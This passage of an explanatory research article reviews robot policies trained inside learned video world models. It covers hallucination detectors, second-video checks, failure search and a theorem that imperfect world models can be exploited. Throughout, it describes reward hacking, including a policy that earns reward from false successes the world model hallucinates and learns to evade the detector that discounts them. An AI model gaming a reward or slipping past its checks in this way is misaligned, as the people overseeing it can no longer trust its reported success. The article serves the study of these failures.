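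The penalty can also block real improvement. Suppose a better grasp works 80% of the time in both worlds, but the footage rarely shows it, so its uncertainty is 0.4. It scores higher than the ordinary grasp only if *λ* is below 0.67, and higher than the pose only if *λ* is above 1, so no value of *λ* gives it the highest score.

### A detector that learns from the world model's mistakes

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the design of WoVR's world model, which generates eight frames at a time. It adds a separate network that gives each eight-frame clip a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

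To train this detector, the researchers fed recorded robot movements from successful and failed attempts into the world model. They then compared the generated clips with the real footage on four measures: how similar the content of the frames was, whether surfaces were at the right distance from the camera, whether things moved along the right paths, and how good the picture looked. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average of the four. The detector learned to predict this score from the generated clip, the robot's movements, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It needs real footage only during training, so it can still be used when a policy practises in generated video, where there is no real footage to compare with.

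People labelled 50 clips from the LIBERO simulator and found hallucinations in 18. When each of these was compared with each clip without hallucinations, the detector gave the hallucinated clip the higher score in about 94% of pairs (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. Because there were so few clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 99%.

Picture quality alone scored 31%, so the hallucinated clips usually had the better pictures. Chen and colleagues advise against judging hallucinations by picture quality, yet it makes up a quarter of the score their detector learned to predict. They call that score a proxy that does not guarantee physical validity. It measures how far a clip departs from the footage, and a clip in which a gripper lifts a carrot it should have missed by a centimetre may differ very little.

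### How far the discount goes

HaWMPO uses the score in a rule called Reward-Soft:

reward used in training = (1 − *α* × hallucination score) × original reward.

A clip with no reward stays at zero, so the rule affects only apparent successes. Most of the published results use an *α* of 0.3, which removes at most 30% of a reward. In the example of the lifting pose, the pose would still earn 0.63 on average even if every clip of it had the maximum score of 1, while a real grasp with a score of 0 would earn 0.60. Even with such perfect detection, the grasp would earn more only if *α* were above one third.

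HaWMPO's training algorithm, GRPO, weakens the discount further because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A false success carries the most weight when it earns the only nonzero reward in its group, but in that case the division cancels the discount. In a group of eight, its advantage is 2.47 whether the reward is 1 or 0.7.

The rule does help when the group also contains a real success. Suppose the real success has a hallucination score of 0.1 and the false one 0.5. Without the rule, both have an advantage of 1.62. With *α* at 0.3, the real success has an advantage of 1.76 and the false one 1.47. With *α* at 1, the advantages are 2.12 and 0.95. Training still makes the false success more probable, but by less than it does the real one.

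### HaWMPO with and without its detector

Chen and colleagues trained policies for 200 steps on three LIBERO suites, starting from one demonstration per task. The table gives success rates in LIBERO.

| Suite | Imitation only | WMPO | Same system without the detector | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
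| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The detector and its discount added 2.8 points on average. If each suite had 500 test attempts, as seems likely from the figures, that is about 1.6 standard errors. The 8-point gain on Spatial is fairly secure, at 2.9 standard errors. The small gain on Object and the small loss on Goal could both be due to chance, especially since the Object score without the detector varied between 49.6% and 54.2% during training.

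A stronger discount helped on Goal, where an *α* of 1 raised success to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more severe hallucination in that suite's rollouts. They write in one place that they chose *α* for each suite and in another that they fixed it at 0.3, but the Goal score in their table is for 0.3. Either way, they needed tests in LIBERO to find the best setting, just as Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real Doom to choose a temperature.

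The paper also presents the fourth column as a reproduction of WoVR, which is a little unfair because it leaves out WoVR's update of the world model halfway through training. Jiang and colleagues reported that WoVR averaged 75.8% on Spatial and Object even without that update, while HaWMPO averages 64.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that the update would help HaWMPO equally, but they did not combine the two.

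On a real G1 robot, the HaWMPO policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at putting a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand. The WoVR policy succeeded in 29 and the imitation policy in 27. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

### Generating the same attempt twice

HaWMPO scores each clip once, while RAW-Dream, a system by Wang and colleagues, compares verdicts across several generated videos. RAW-Dream's world model is a diffusion model, so the same movements can produce different videos from different starting noise. Whenever the judge model accepts a rollout, RAW-Dream generates the video again from the same movements and fresh noise, and the judge model evaluates the new version.

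If the judge rejects the second video, the rollout gets the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero and it doesn't affect the update. If this happens to more than two rollouts in a group of eight, the algorithm drops the whole group. Only apparent successes need a second video, so generation takes about 1.3 times as long with the check.

Wang and colleagues particularly needed such a check because they wanted a world model that works for tasks it has never seen. They trained it on noisy attempts at 90 LIBERO tasks and tested it on four other suites. In a second version, they added ten demonstrations from each test suite. Imitation alone succeeded in 43.4% of attempts on average.

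| World model | Second video | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No footage of the test suite | No | 64.0% | 46.0% | 56.8% | 30.8% | 49.4% |
| No footage of the test suite | Yes | 65.8% | 47.2% | 60.2% | 35.8% | 52.3% |
| Ten demonstrations added | No | 72.4% | 56.4% | 58.2% | 30.8% | 54.5% |
| Ten demonstrations added | Yes | 73.2% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 36.6% | 57.1% |

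Most of the gains are small, but all eight are in the same direction. If the check had no effect, that would happen about once in 256 times. The gains are largest on the long tasks, where random differences have more time to build up. On a real arm, training in the world model raised success from 50.0% to 71.7% over 120 trials per policy. The real-arm test didn't include a policy trained in the world model without the second video, so it doesn't show what the check contributed.

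Requiring two videos to agree filters out most flukes. If a failed attempt has a 10% chance of looking like a success in each video, it looks like a success in both only 1% of the time. But the lifting pose looks successful 90% of the time, so it passes both judgments 81% of the time. Another 9% of its rollouts are dropped from the comparison, which leaves it with a success rate of 89% among those that count. The genuine grasp's success rate is still 60%. An agent can exploit only errors that recur, and those are the most likely to appear again in a second video. The check probably helps mainly by removing noise from training.

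### Discarding rollouts beyond the knowledge boundary

Another way to look for doubtful predictions is to compare several models. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4. Five small networks learn alongside its world model to predict the next frame in compressed form. They tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The method uses their disagreement to estimate the "knowledge boundary", the limit beyond which the world model's predictions are no longer reliable.

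The method flags a step if disagreement is more than two standard deviations above its running average for that point in a rollout. If it flags at least a quarter of the steps, the policy doesn't learn from that rollout. Disagreement rises naturally as a rollout gets longer, so one threshold for all steps would penalise later steps. In a direct comparison, separate averages for each step worked better.

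The agent also earns a bonus for disagreement, which encourages it to explore where the world model is weak. In the CARLA driving simulator, it drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for plain DreamerV3, but its crashes were about 25% more intense. Filtering and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, so the headline results come from both. The agent also kept collecting experience in the real environment (here, the simulator), which could correct the world model's errors.

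If the policy gradually moves into a region where disagreement is high, the running average rises too. At the published setting, the weight of the old average halves after about 139 updates. The method can therefore start keeping rollouts with a level of disagreement that would once have led it to discard them. Five networks that learned from the same recordings can also all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement is low from the start.

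### StressDream's search for failure

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more aggressive approach than generating a second random video, by searching for starting noise that makes the same movements fail. A person describes the failure in words, such as coffee beans spilling, and a vision-language model estimates how well the generated video matches. The algorithm then adjusts the noise to improve the match, in ten steps for a robot arm. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce failures that the world model would never generate from ordinary noise.

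They first tried this on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random 20% of the time. They knew the simulation's rules, so they could calculate which of 5,000 action sequences could really end in failure. The search found possible failures that random samples missed, with few false alarms. Without the restriction on the noise, false alarms became common.

For robot arms, Seo and colleagues took 100 recorded attempts that had failed and checked whether the world model would reproduce each failure. The share it reproduced rose from 54% to 94%. The test included no successful attempts, so a model that showed every attempt failing would have scored 100%. There is some evidence that this model does not do that, since the search produced a spill from an open bag of coffee but not from a closed one or from an open bag of sticky candies.

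They then used the search to improve the policy π0.5, with 40 successful demonstrations per task. Demonstrations that failed in the steered video counted a tenth as much as those that still succeeded. For instance, if a demonstrator dropped an open bag from high above the table without spilling anything, the method would teach the robot to put the bag down more carefully. Success rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task.

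This is good evidence that the search identifies risky movements, but the policy had no opportunity to exploit the world model. It learned only from demonstrations that had succeeded in reality, and was never trained for reward in generated video. If it had been, the search could have caught the lifting pose that works in 90% of videos by finding one of the 10% where it fails. It would also have found failures of the genuine grasp, which is far from perfect. And if the box jumped into the hand in every video, the search would find no failure. Seo and colleagues saw a similar limit in driving, where a model that had not been trained on collisions could not show one even when they steered it towards a crash.

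They warn that the search may exploit its own judge, raising the score without meaningfully changing the video. Their world models also take several minutes to generate a video, which is another obstacle to using the search in reinforcement learning.

### How well detectors find errors

All these methods depend on a signal that rises when the video is wrong. Hansen and Wang provide the strongest evidence for such signals. They compared three signals, none of which requires labelled examples, with the actual error on 9,000 clips from 200 simulated tasks.

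One signal measures how much the predicted frame changes when it is turned into a picture and compressed again, a process that may not preserve a distorted object. Another measures how much the prediction shifts between denoising steps, and a third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of movement. Each signal then had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the generated video, where 1 would mean that it ranked the clips by error perfectly.

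That is high, but the error was measured by comparing pixels, which can miss a false grasp. The clips came from held-out recordings of tasks the world model had learned, and a policy in training may encounter situations unlike those in the recordings. Hansen and Wang also caution that their results come from a fairly small model and simulated tasks, and may not carry over to larger models or real robots.

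*MEND* (2026) compares two other signals. One estimates whether the predicted situation could plausibly follow the current one, and it scored 0.80 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. The other checks whether the prediction fits the robot's movement, and it did no better than guessing. The world model generates its prediction from the movement, so even a hallucinated prediction usually fits. In the jumping box example, the hand moves exactly as commanded, and the error is in the box.

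Video models can also learn to estimate their own reliability. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict the chance that each small part of a frame is accurate. In examples from robot video, it gave low confidence to the kinds of error a policy could exploit, such as a green object that appeared in the gripper and a carrot that the robot picked up out of nowhere.

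The model's confidence was well calibrated: about 80% of the parts with 80% confidence were accurate. But calibration doesn't guarantee that a detector can find the errors. If 90% of all parts are accurate, a detector that always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which parts are wrong. Across the frames, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another, where −1 would be ideal. Mei and colleagues note that their guarantee of calibration holds only for situations like those in the training data. The model still marked doubtful regions in 50 tests with unfamiliar objects, lighting and other changes, but a policy optimized for reward over thousands of rollouts can move further from the training data than a change in lighting does.

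### What happens when a policy trains against the detector

A detector can fail when the world model is confidently wrong. If the humanoid's footage did teach its world model that a lifting pose comes with a box in the hand, the model could generate the same clean video from any starting noise, and five networks trained on that footage could all predict the same thing. A detector like HaWMPO's might do better, because it learns directly from comparisons with real footage. But it would need recordings of an empty hand in that pose, and those recordings could also teach the world model to show the box staying on the table.

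Training also pushes the policy toward false successes that the detector misses, because the policy loses reward when the detector reacts. For example, ten variants of the lifting pose might all work 90% of the time in the model. The detector gives nine of them a score of 0.8 but misses the tenth, which scores 0.1. With *α* at 1, the nine each get a reward of 0.18 and the tenth gets 0.81, more than the 0.60 for a real grasp. The detector would catch 90% of a random sample of these poses, but after training the policy uses only the tenth, so the detector catches none.

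The policy has limited freedom to evade a detector because it controls the robot's movements, not the pixels. There may be no version of an exploit that fools both the judge and the detector. HaWMPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which limits its search for exploits. A detector can be useful even if it misses some exploits, as long as those exploits earn less reward than doing the task properly.

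The three projects here that trained policies by reinforcement learning with such a check don't show whether detectors stay accurate under this pressure. Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues report success rates and scores, but not how accurate the check was on rollouts from the policy it had helped to train. HaWMPO's advantage on Spatial shrank from 11.6 points after 80 training steps to 8.0 after 200. The policy may have been learning to evade the detector, but the version without a detector may instead have been catching up, and the change is small enough to be due to chance.

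RAW-Dream's results on the Object suite are more worrying. In the world model that had seen no Object footage, training without the second video raised real success from 46.4% to 53.2% after 10 steps, but it fell to 46.0% after 20. With the second video, success was 49.0% after 10 steps and 47.2% after 20, so the check did not preserve an improvement either. Wang and colleagues stopped training on this suite after 20 steps because longer runs tended to produce groups in which every rollout counted as a success. They don't say which world models this happened in. If it happened in the one that had seen no Object footage, the policy was succeeding almost every time in the generated video, even with the second judgments, while failing more than half of its attempts in LIBERO.

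## A proof that imperfect world models can be exploited

A detector can miss an exploit, and a repaired world model can contain new ones. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, an imperfect world model can almost never be free of exploits. But they define exploitation differently from most robotics researchers, and include cases that would do no noticeable harm.

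### Policies in the wrong order

The definition compares two policies, A and B, by their average return (total reward) in the world model and in reality. The two policies are inverted if

return of A in the model > return of B in the model, but return of A in reality < return of B in reality.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable if at least one pair of the policies under consideration is inverted. The false lifting pose and the ordinary grasp from the earlier example are such a pair. Quevedo and colleagues' ordinary robot policy and the slightly noisy one they tested may be a real example.

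Whether a model is exploitable depends only on how it ranks policies. A model that halved every policy's success rate would be badly wrong but not exploitable. Some exploits in the usual sense are not inversions. The robot that waved its empty gripper until a carrot appeared scored higher in the model than the original policy but the same in reality, so the two policies are not inverted. If it also grasped slightly worse, with a real success rate of 59% instead of 60%, it would still score far higher in the model, and the one-point drop in reality would make the pair an inversion.

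The main theorem proves that an inverted pair always exists if the following conditions hold. The number of states and actions must be finite. In each world, the policies must not all earn the same return, and ranking the policies by return must not give exactly the same order in both worlds. The set of policies must also contain an open subset, which means it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set.

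The theorem's conclusion is stronger than its assumption that the orders differ, because two orders can differ only in their ties. For example, a model might score two policies equally when one is better, and rank every other pair correctly. The theorem rules this out by showing that if the model's order is wrong at all, it ranks some pair of policies backwards.

### Why a small disagreement is enough

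Suppose a robot's policy has two adjustable habits, slowing down near the carrot and opening its gripper wide. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate changes when the robot does each slightly more often.

| Change to the policy | In the world model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down more often | +2 | +1 |
| Open wide more often | +1 | +2 |
| Slow down more often but open wide less often | +1 | −1 |

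The model correctly predicts that both habits help and is wrong only about which one helps more. That error is enough to cause an inversion, where the policy in the last row scores higher than the original in the model but lower in reality.

A gradient is the list of such effects for every adjustable probability. If the gradients in the two worlds point in different directions at any policy in the open subset, some combination of small changes raises the score in one world and lowers it in the other. To rule this out, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the returns are smooth enough functions of the action probabilities for this agreement to extend to all policies. All policies would then rank in the same order in both worlds, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that they don't.

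The theorem also applies to policies within any fixed margin of the best score, so inversions are not confined to bad policies that no sensible training method would produce. A nearly optimal policy that occasionally tries every action can change slightly in any direction and stay within the margin, so the set of policies within the margin contains an open subset. The set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state also contains one.

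How much this matters depends on whether the margin is measured in real scores or in the model's scores. If two policies are both within one point of the best real score, choosing the worse one loses at most one point. But the real difference could be much larger between policies that are within one point of the best score in the model, and training selects for high scores in the model.

A video world has far more possible frames than a neural network has adjustable numbers, so the network can't set its action probabilities separately for each frame. The policies it can represent are a thin slice of all policies and contain no open subset, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an inversion among them. But the argument about the two habits still works if the network can adjust the habits separately and the world model misjudges their relative value.

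The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states and actions or partly observed worlds, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave to future work. For example, a robot arm moves continuously, and a camera image doesn't show what is behind the robot.

### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) considered a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the robot's reward function counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The robot's reward function and the owner's are therefore a hackable pair. If the robot's reward function counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between two choices of rooms,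 even though it ignores the kitchen.

The reward function becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the attic on half of days and the kitchen every day. The reward function counts only the attic, so it scores the first robot higher, 0.6 to 0.5. The owner values both rooms equally and prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies containing an open subset, two reward functions are hackable if neither is constant across the policies and they rank the policies differently.

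Their proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is the sum of the reward for each state and action multiplied by how often the policy visits it. The proof doesn't carry over to world models because changing the world model, unlike changing the reward function, changes how often the policy visits each state and action. The proof from gradients covers both cases and yields the older theorem as a special case.

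Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that if a world model puts two policies in the wrong order, some wrong reward function would put them in the same wrong order in the real world. Researchers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether to repair the video model or the judge. They need a further test, such as giving the judge real footage.

The two problems differ when there are only finitely many policies to compare, such as ten saved versions from a training run. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always a different, non-constant reward function that produces no inversions among them. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition missing from their proof. No such result holds for world models, and it is not known whether any simple condition can guarantee that a finite set is safe.

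### A horizon that rules out large inversions

Some inversion nearly always exists, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider how large it is. They call two worlds *e*-exploitable if the worlds rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than *e*. The lifting pose beats the grasp by 30 points in the model and loses by 60 in reality, so this pair makes the two worlds *e*-exploitable for any *e* below 30.

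The guarantee against such inversions depends on how far into the future rewards count. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, whose weight is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps when γ is 0.9, though later rewards still count a little. The same number is the highest possible return.

The other quantity is the model's largest error, *d*. For each state and action, one can compare the probabilities of what happens next in the two worlds and work out what share of the probability the model has put in the wrong place. If the model gives a 90% chance that the box ends up in the hand and the true chance is zero, the error is 0.9. The value of *d* is the largest such error over all states and actions. No pair can be inverted by more than *e* in both worlds if the effective horizon is at most

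H = [(1 + *e*) + √((1 − *e*)² + 4*e*/*d*)] ÷ 2.

With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11. A model that is never more than 1% wrong about the next step can't invert two policies by more than 1 point of return when the highest possible return is 11.

The formula builds on a result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which limits how far one policy's return can differ between two worlds. If the worlds agree on at least 99% of the probability at every step, they agree on at least 0.99 × 0.99 of it after two steps, and so on. Older versions of the lemma add up the errors, even after their total exceeds 100% of the probability. With a 1% error and an effective horizon of 1,440 steps, the older limit is about 20,700, although no return can exceed 1,440. The newer limit is 1,346.

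If one policy beats another by more than *e* in one world and loses to it by more than *e* in the other, the two gaps add up to more than 2*e*. At least one policy's return must therefore differ between the worlds by more than *e*. If the lemma rules out a difference that large, it also rules out this inversion.

For longer tasks, it makes more sense to tolerate inversions of up to a fixed share of the highest possible return. In the table, that share is a tenth, and the agent takes 24 actions per second, which matches Genie 3's frame rate.

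| Effective horizon | Tolerated inversion, *e* | Largest permitted error, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 24 steps (1 second) | 2.4 | 0.0048 |
| 240 steps (10 seconds) | 24 | 0.00046 |
| 1,440 steps (1 minute) | 144 | 0.00008 |

For one minute, the model may therefore misplace at most about 0.008% of the probability for any action in any state. The limit is this strict partly because discounting still gives weight to rewards after the first minute. Lobel and Parr also give a version for rollouts that stop after a fixed number of steps. With that version, the same argument raises the limit to about 0.015%, which is hardly easier to achieve.

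The lemma also limits the harm from training in the model. In the real environment, the policy that scores highest in the model falls short of the best policy by at most twice the largest difference between any policy's return in the model and its real return. In the one-minute case, this limit is 288 points out of 1,440, or a fifth.

### One bad prediction spoils the guarantee

Because *d* is a maximum, accuracy in other situations doesn't lower it. Suppose a humanoid's world model is perfect except for one hand pose, where it shows the box jumping into the hand with 90% probability. Then *d* is 0.9, and tolerating an inversion of 144 gives a safe horizon of about 145 steps. The highest possible return over that horizon is also 145, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

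For video, *d* can be high even when the model's errors don't affect returns. If each distinct frame counts as a state, a frame that shows a carrot in the right place but one shade too dark is a different state from the true frame. A model that always got the shade wrong would have a *d* of 1, the maximum, even though every policy might still earn the right return.

No one could measure a *d* as small as the table requires, either. Suppose a team tests only one yes-or-no outcome from a single pose, such as whether the box moves, and the model always shows it staying still. To show with 95% confidence that the real chance of movement is below 0.00008, the team would need about 39,000 real trials without a single movement. It would then have to repeat this for every other state and action.

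Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible from *d* alone by constructing two worlds that reach the limit. In one, the first of two buttons keeps the agent in a rewarding state and the second may drop it out for good. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Most errors do less damage than this worst case. The paper's toy examples have three states and a highest possible return of 10. The pair of worlds with a *d* of 0.81 had a largest inversion of only 0.66, although the guarantee excluded only inversions above 8.79. Another pair had a smaller *d*, 0.64, but its largest inversion was 4.35, against a guaranteed limit of 8.52. A third pair had a *d* of 0.14 and no inversions among the policies considered.

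Later work supports the view that the size of an error matters less than where it occurs. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which one action succeeds half the time in both reality and the model, while a second succeeds slightly less often than that in reality and slightly more often in the model. If the second action's rates are 49% and 51%, an error of two percentage points makes the model rank the worse action first. In another example, the model is completely wrong about a step that no longer affects the reward, so every policy still gets the correct score.

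The same paper shows that a single model can be safe for some comparisons but not others. A third action that always succeeds beats the first by 50 points, so an error of two points can't reverse that comparison. This suggests checking the comparison that training depends on, rather than certifying the whole model. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring an error in the predicted next state only by its effect on the return that follows.

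### Whether training finds the inversion

The theorem guarantees that an inverted pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. In the example of the two habits, an algorithm that follows the model's gradient would increase both in a ratio of two to one. If it increased slowing down by two units and opening wide by one, success would rise by 5 points in the model and by 4 in reality, even though an inverted pair exists.

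Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition is symmetric, so a policy with a low training score and a high real value can form an inverted pair even though training is unlikely to discover it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

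*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) avoids this problem by defining reward hacking for a single update. An update counts as hacking only if it raises the training reward and lowers the intended reward. The same definition would suit world models. A team could test each saved version of a policy in the model and on the robot, and look for updates after which the score rose in the model but fell on the robot. Because robot trials are noisy, this test would catch only large drops.

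Strong optimisation makes inversions more relevant, because it selects from the top of the model's ranking. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tests LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed descriptions of a scene instead of video. For each starting point, the researchers scored 300 action sequences by the model's predicted outcomes, then by the actual outcomes. The two top-30 lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 sequences on average, depending on the task. Two random lists would share 3 on average.

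On two of the four tasks, scoring the actual outcomes rather than the predicted ones selected action sequences that worked better physically, so prediction errors had led to worse choices there. On a third, a cube task, even the scores for actual outcomes were unrelated to physical success, so the scoring was at least partly at fault. The test covered only planning, in which a program chooses among action sequences, and did not involve a policy trained in the model.

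### What this means for repairs and shorter rollouts

If the theorem's conditions hold, no repair removes every inversion unless the repaired model puts all policies in the right order. Seven rounds of repair on the humanoid's model would not have achieved that. But repairs can make inversions too small to matter. Suppose new footage corrected the model's estimates to +1.1 for slowing down and +2 for opening wide, when the true effects are +1 and +2. The policy could still slow down two units more often and open wide 1.05 units less often, gaining 0.1 points in the model and losing 0.1 in reality, but hardly anyone would notice a loss that small on a robot.

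The worst-case error is a poor measure of such progress. If a model shows ten false lifting poses, each with an error of 0.9, *d* is still 0.9 after nine are removed. Choosing the model with the lowest average prediction error can also be a mistake. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) independently tested three versions of LeWorldModel on a navigation task, and the version that predicted single steps best was the worst at long-range planning. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so the better predictions may not have caused the worse planning.

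It is more useful to check whether a repair has corrected the ranking of particular policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the 2022 definition "particularly strict", proves that its repaired reward function is unhackable for just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. For a world model, the corresponding pair would be the policy before training and the policy after training in the repaired model. Running both on the robot would show whether the model had ranked them correctly, but not whether it would rank the next policy correctly.

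The formula supports shorter rollouts, such as WoVR's late starts, because a shorter horizon permits a larger error. For example, if the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, as in World-Gymnast, and the model is at most 1% wrong at each step, its success rate for a policy can be off by up to 33 percentage points after 40 steps, but by less than 10 after ten. With ten steps, then, one policy can't beat another by 10 points or more in the model and also lose to it by 10 points or more in reality. Shorter rollouts help with errors that accumulate, but not with a single badly wrong step such as the box's jump.

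A short horizon also prevents the agent from learning from rewards that lie beyond it, a drawback the formula leaves out. *HaM-World* (2026) measured both effects in a planner that searched for good actions inside a world model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual horizon of 6. The planner's errors had little time to build up because it received a real observation after every step, whereas a policy training inside a video model gets no such correction until the rollout ends.
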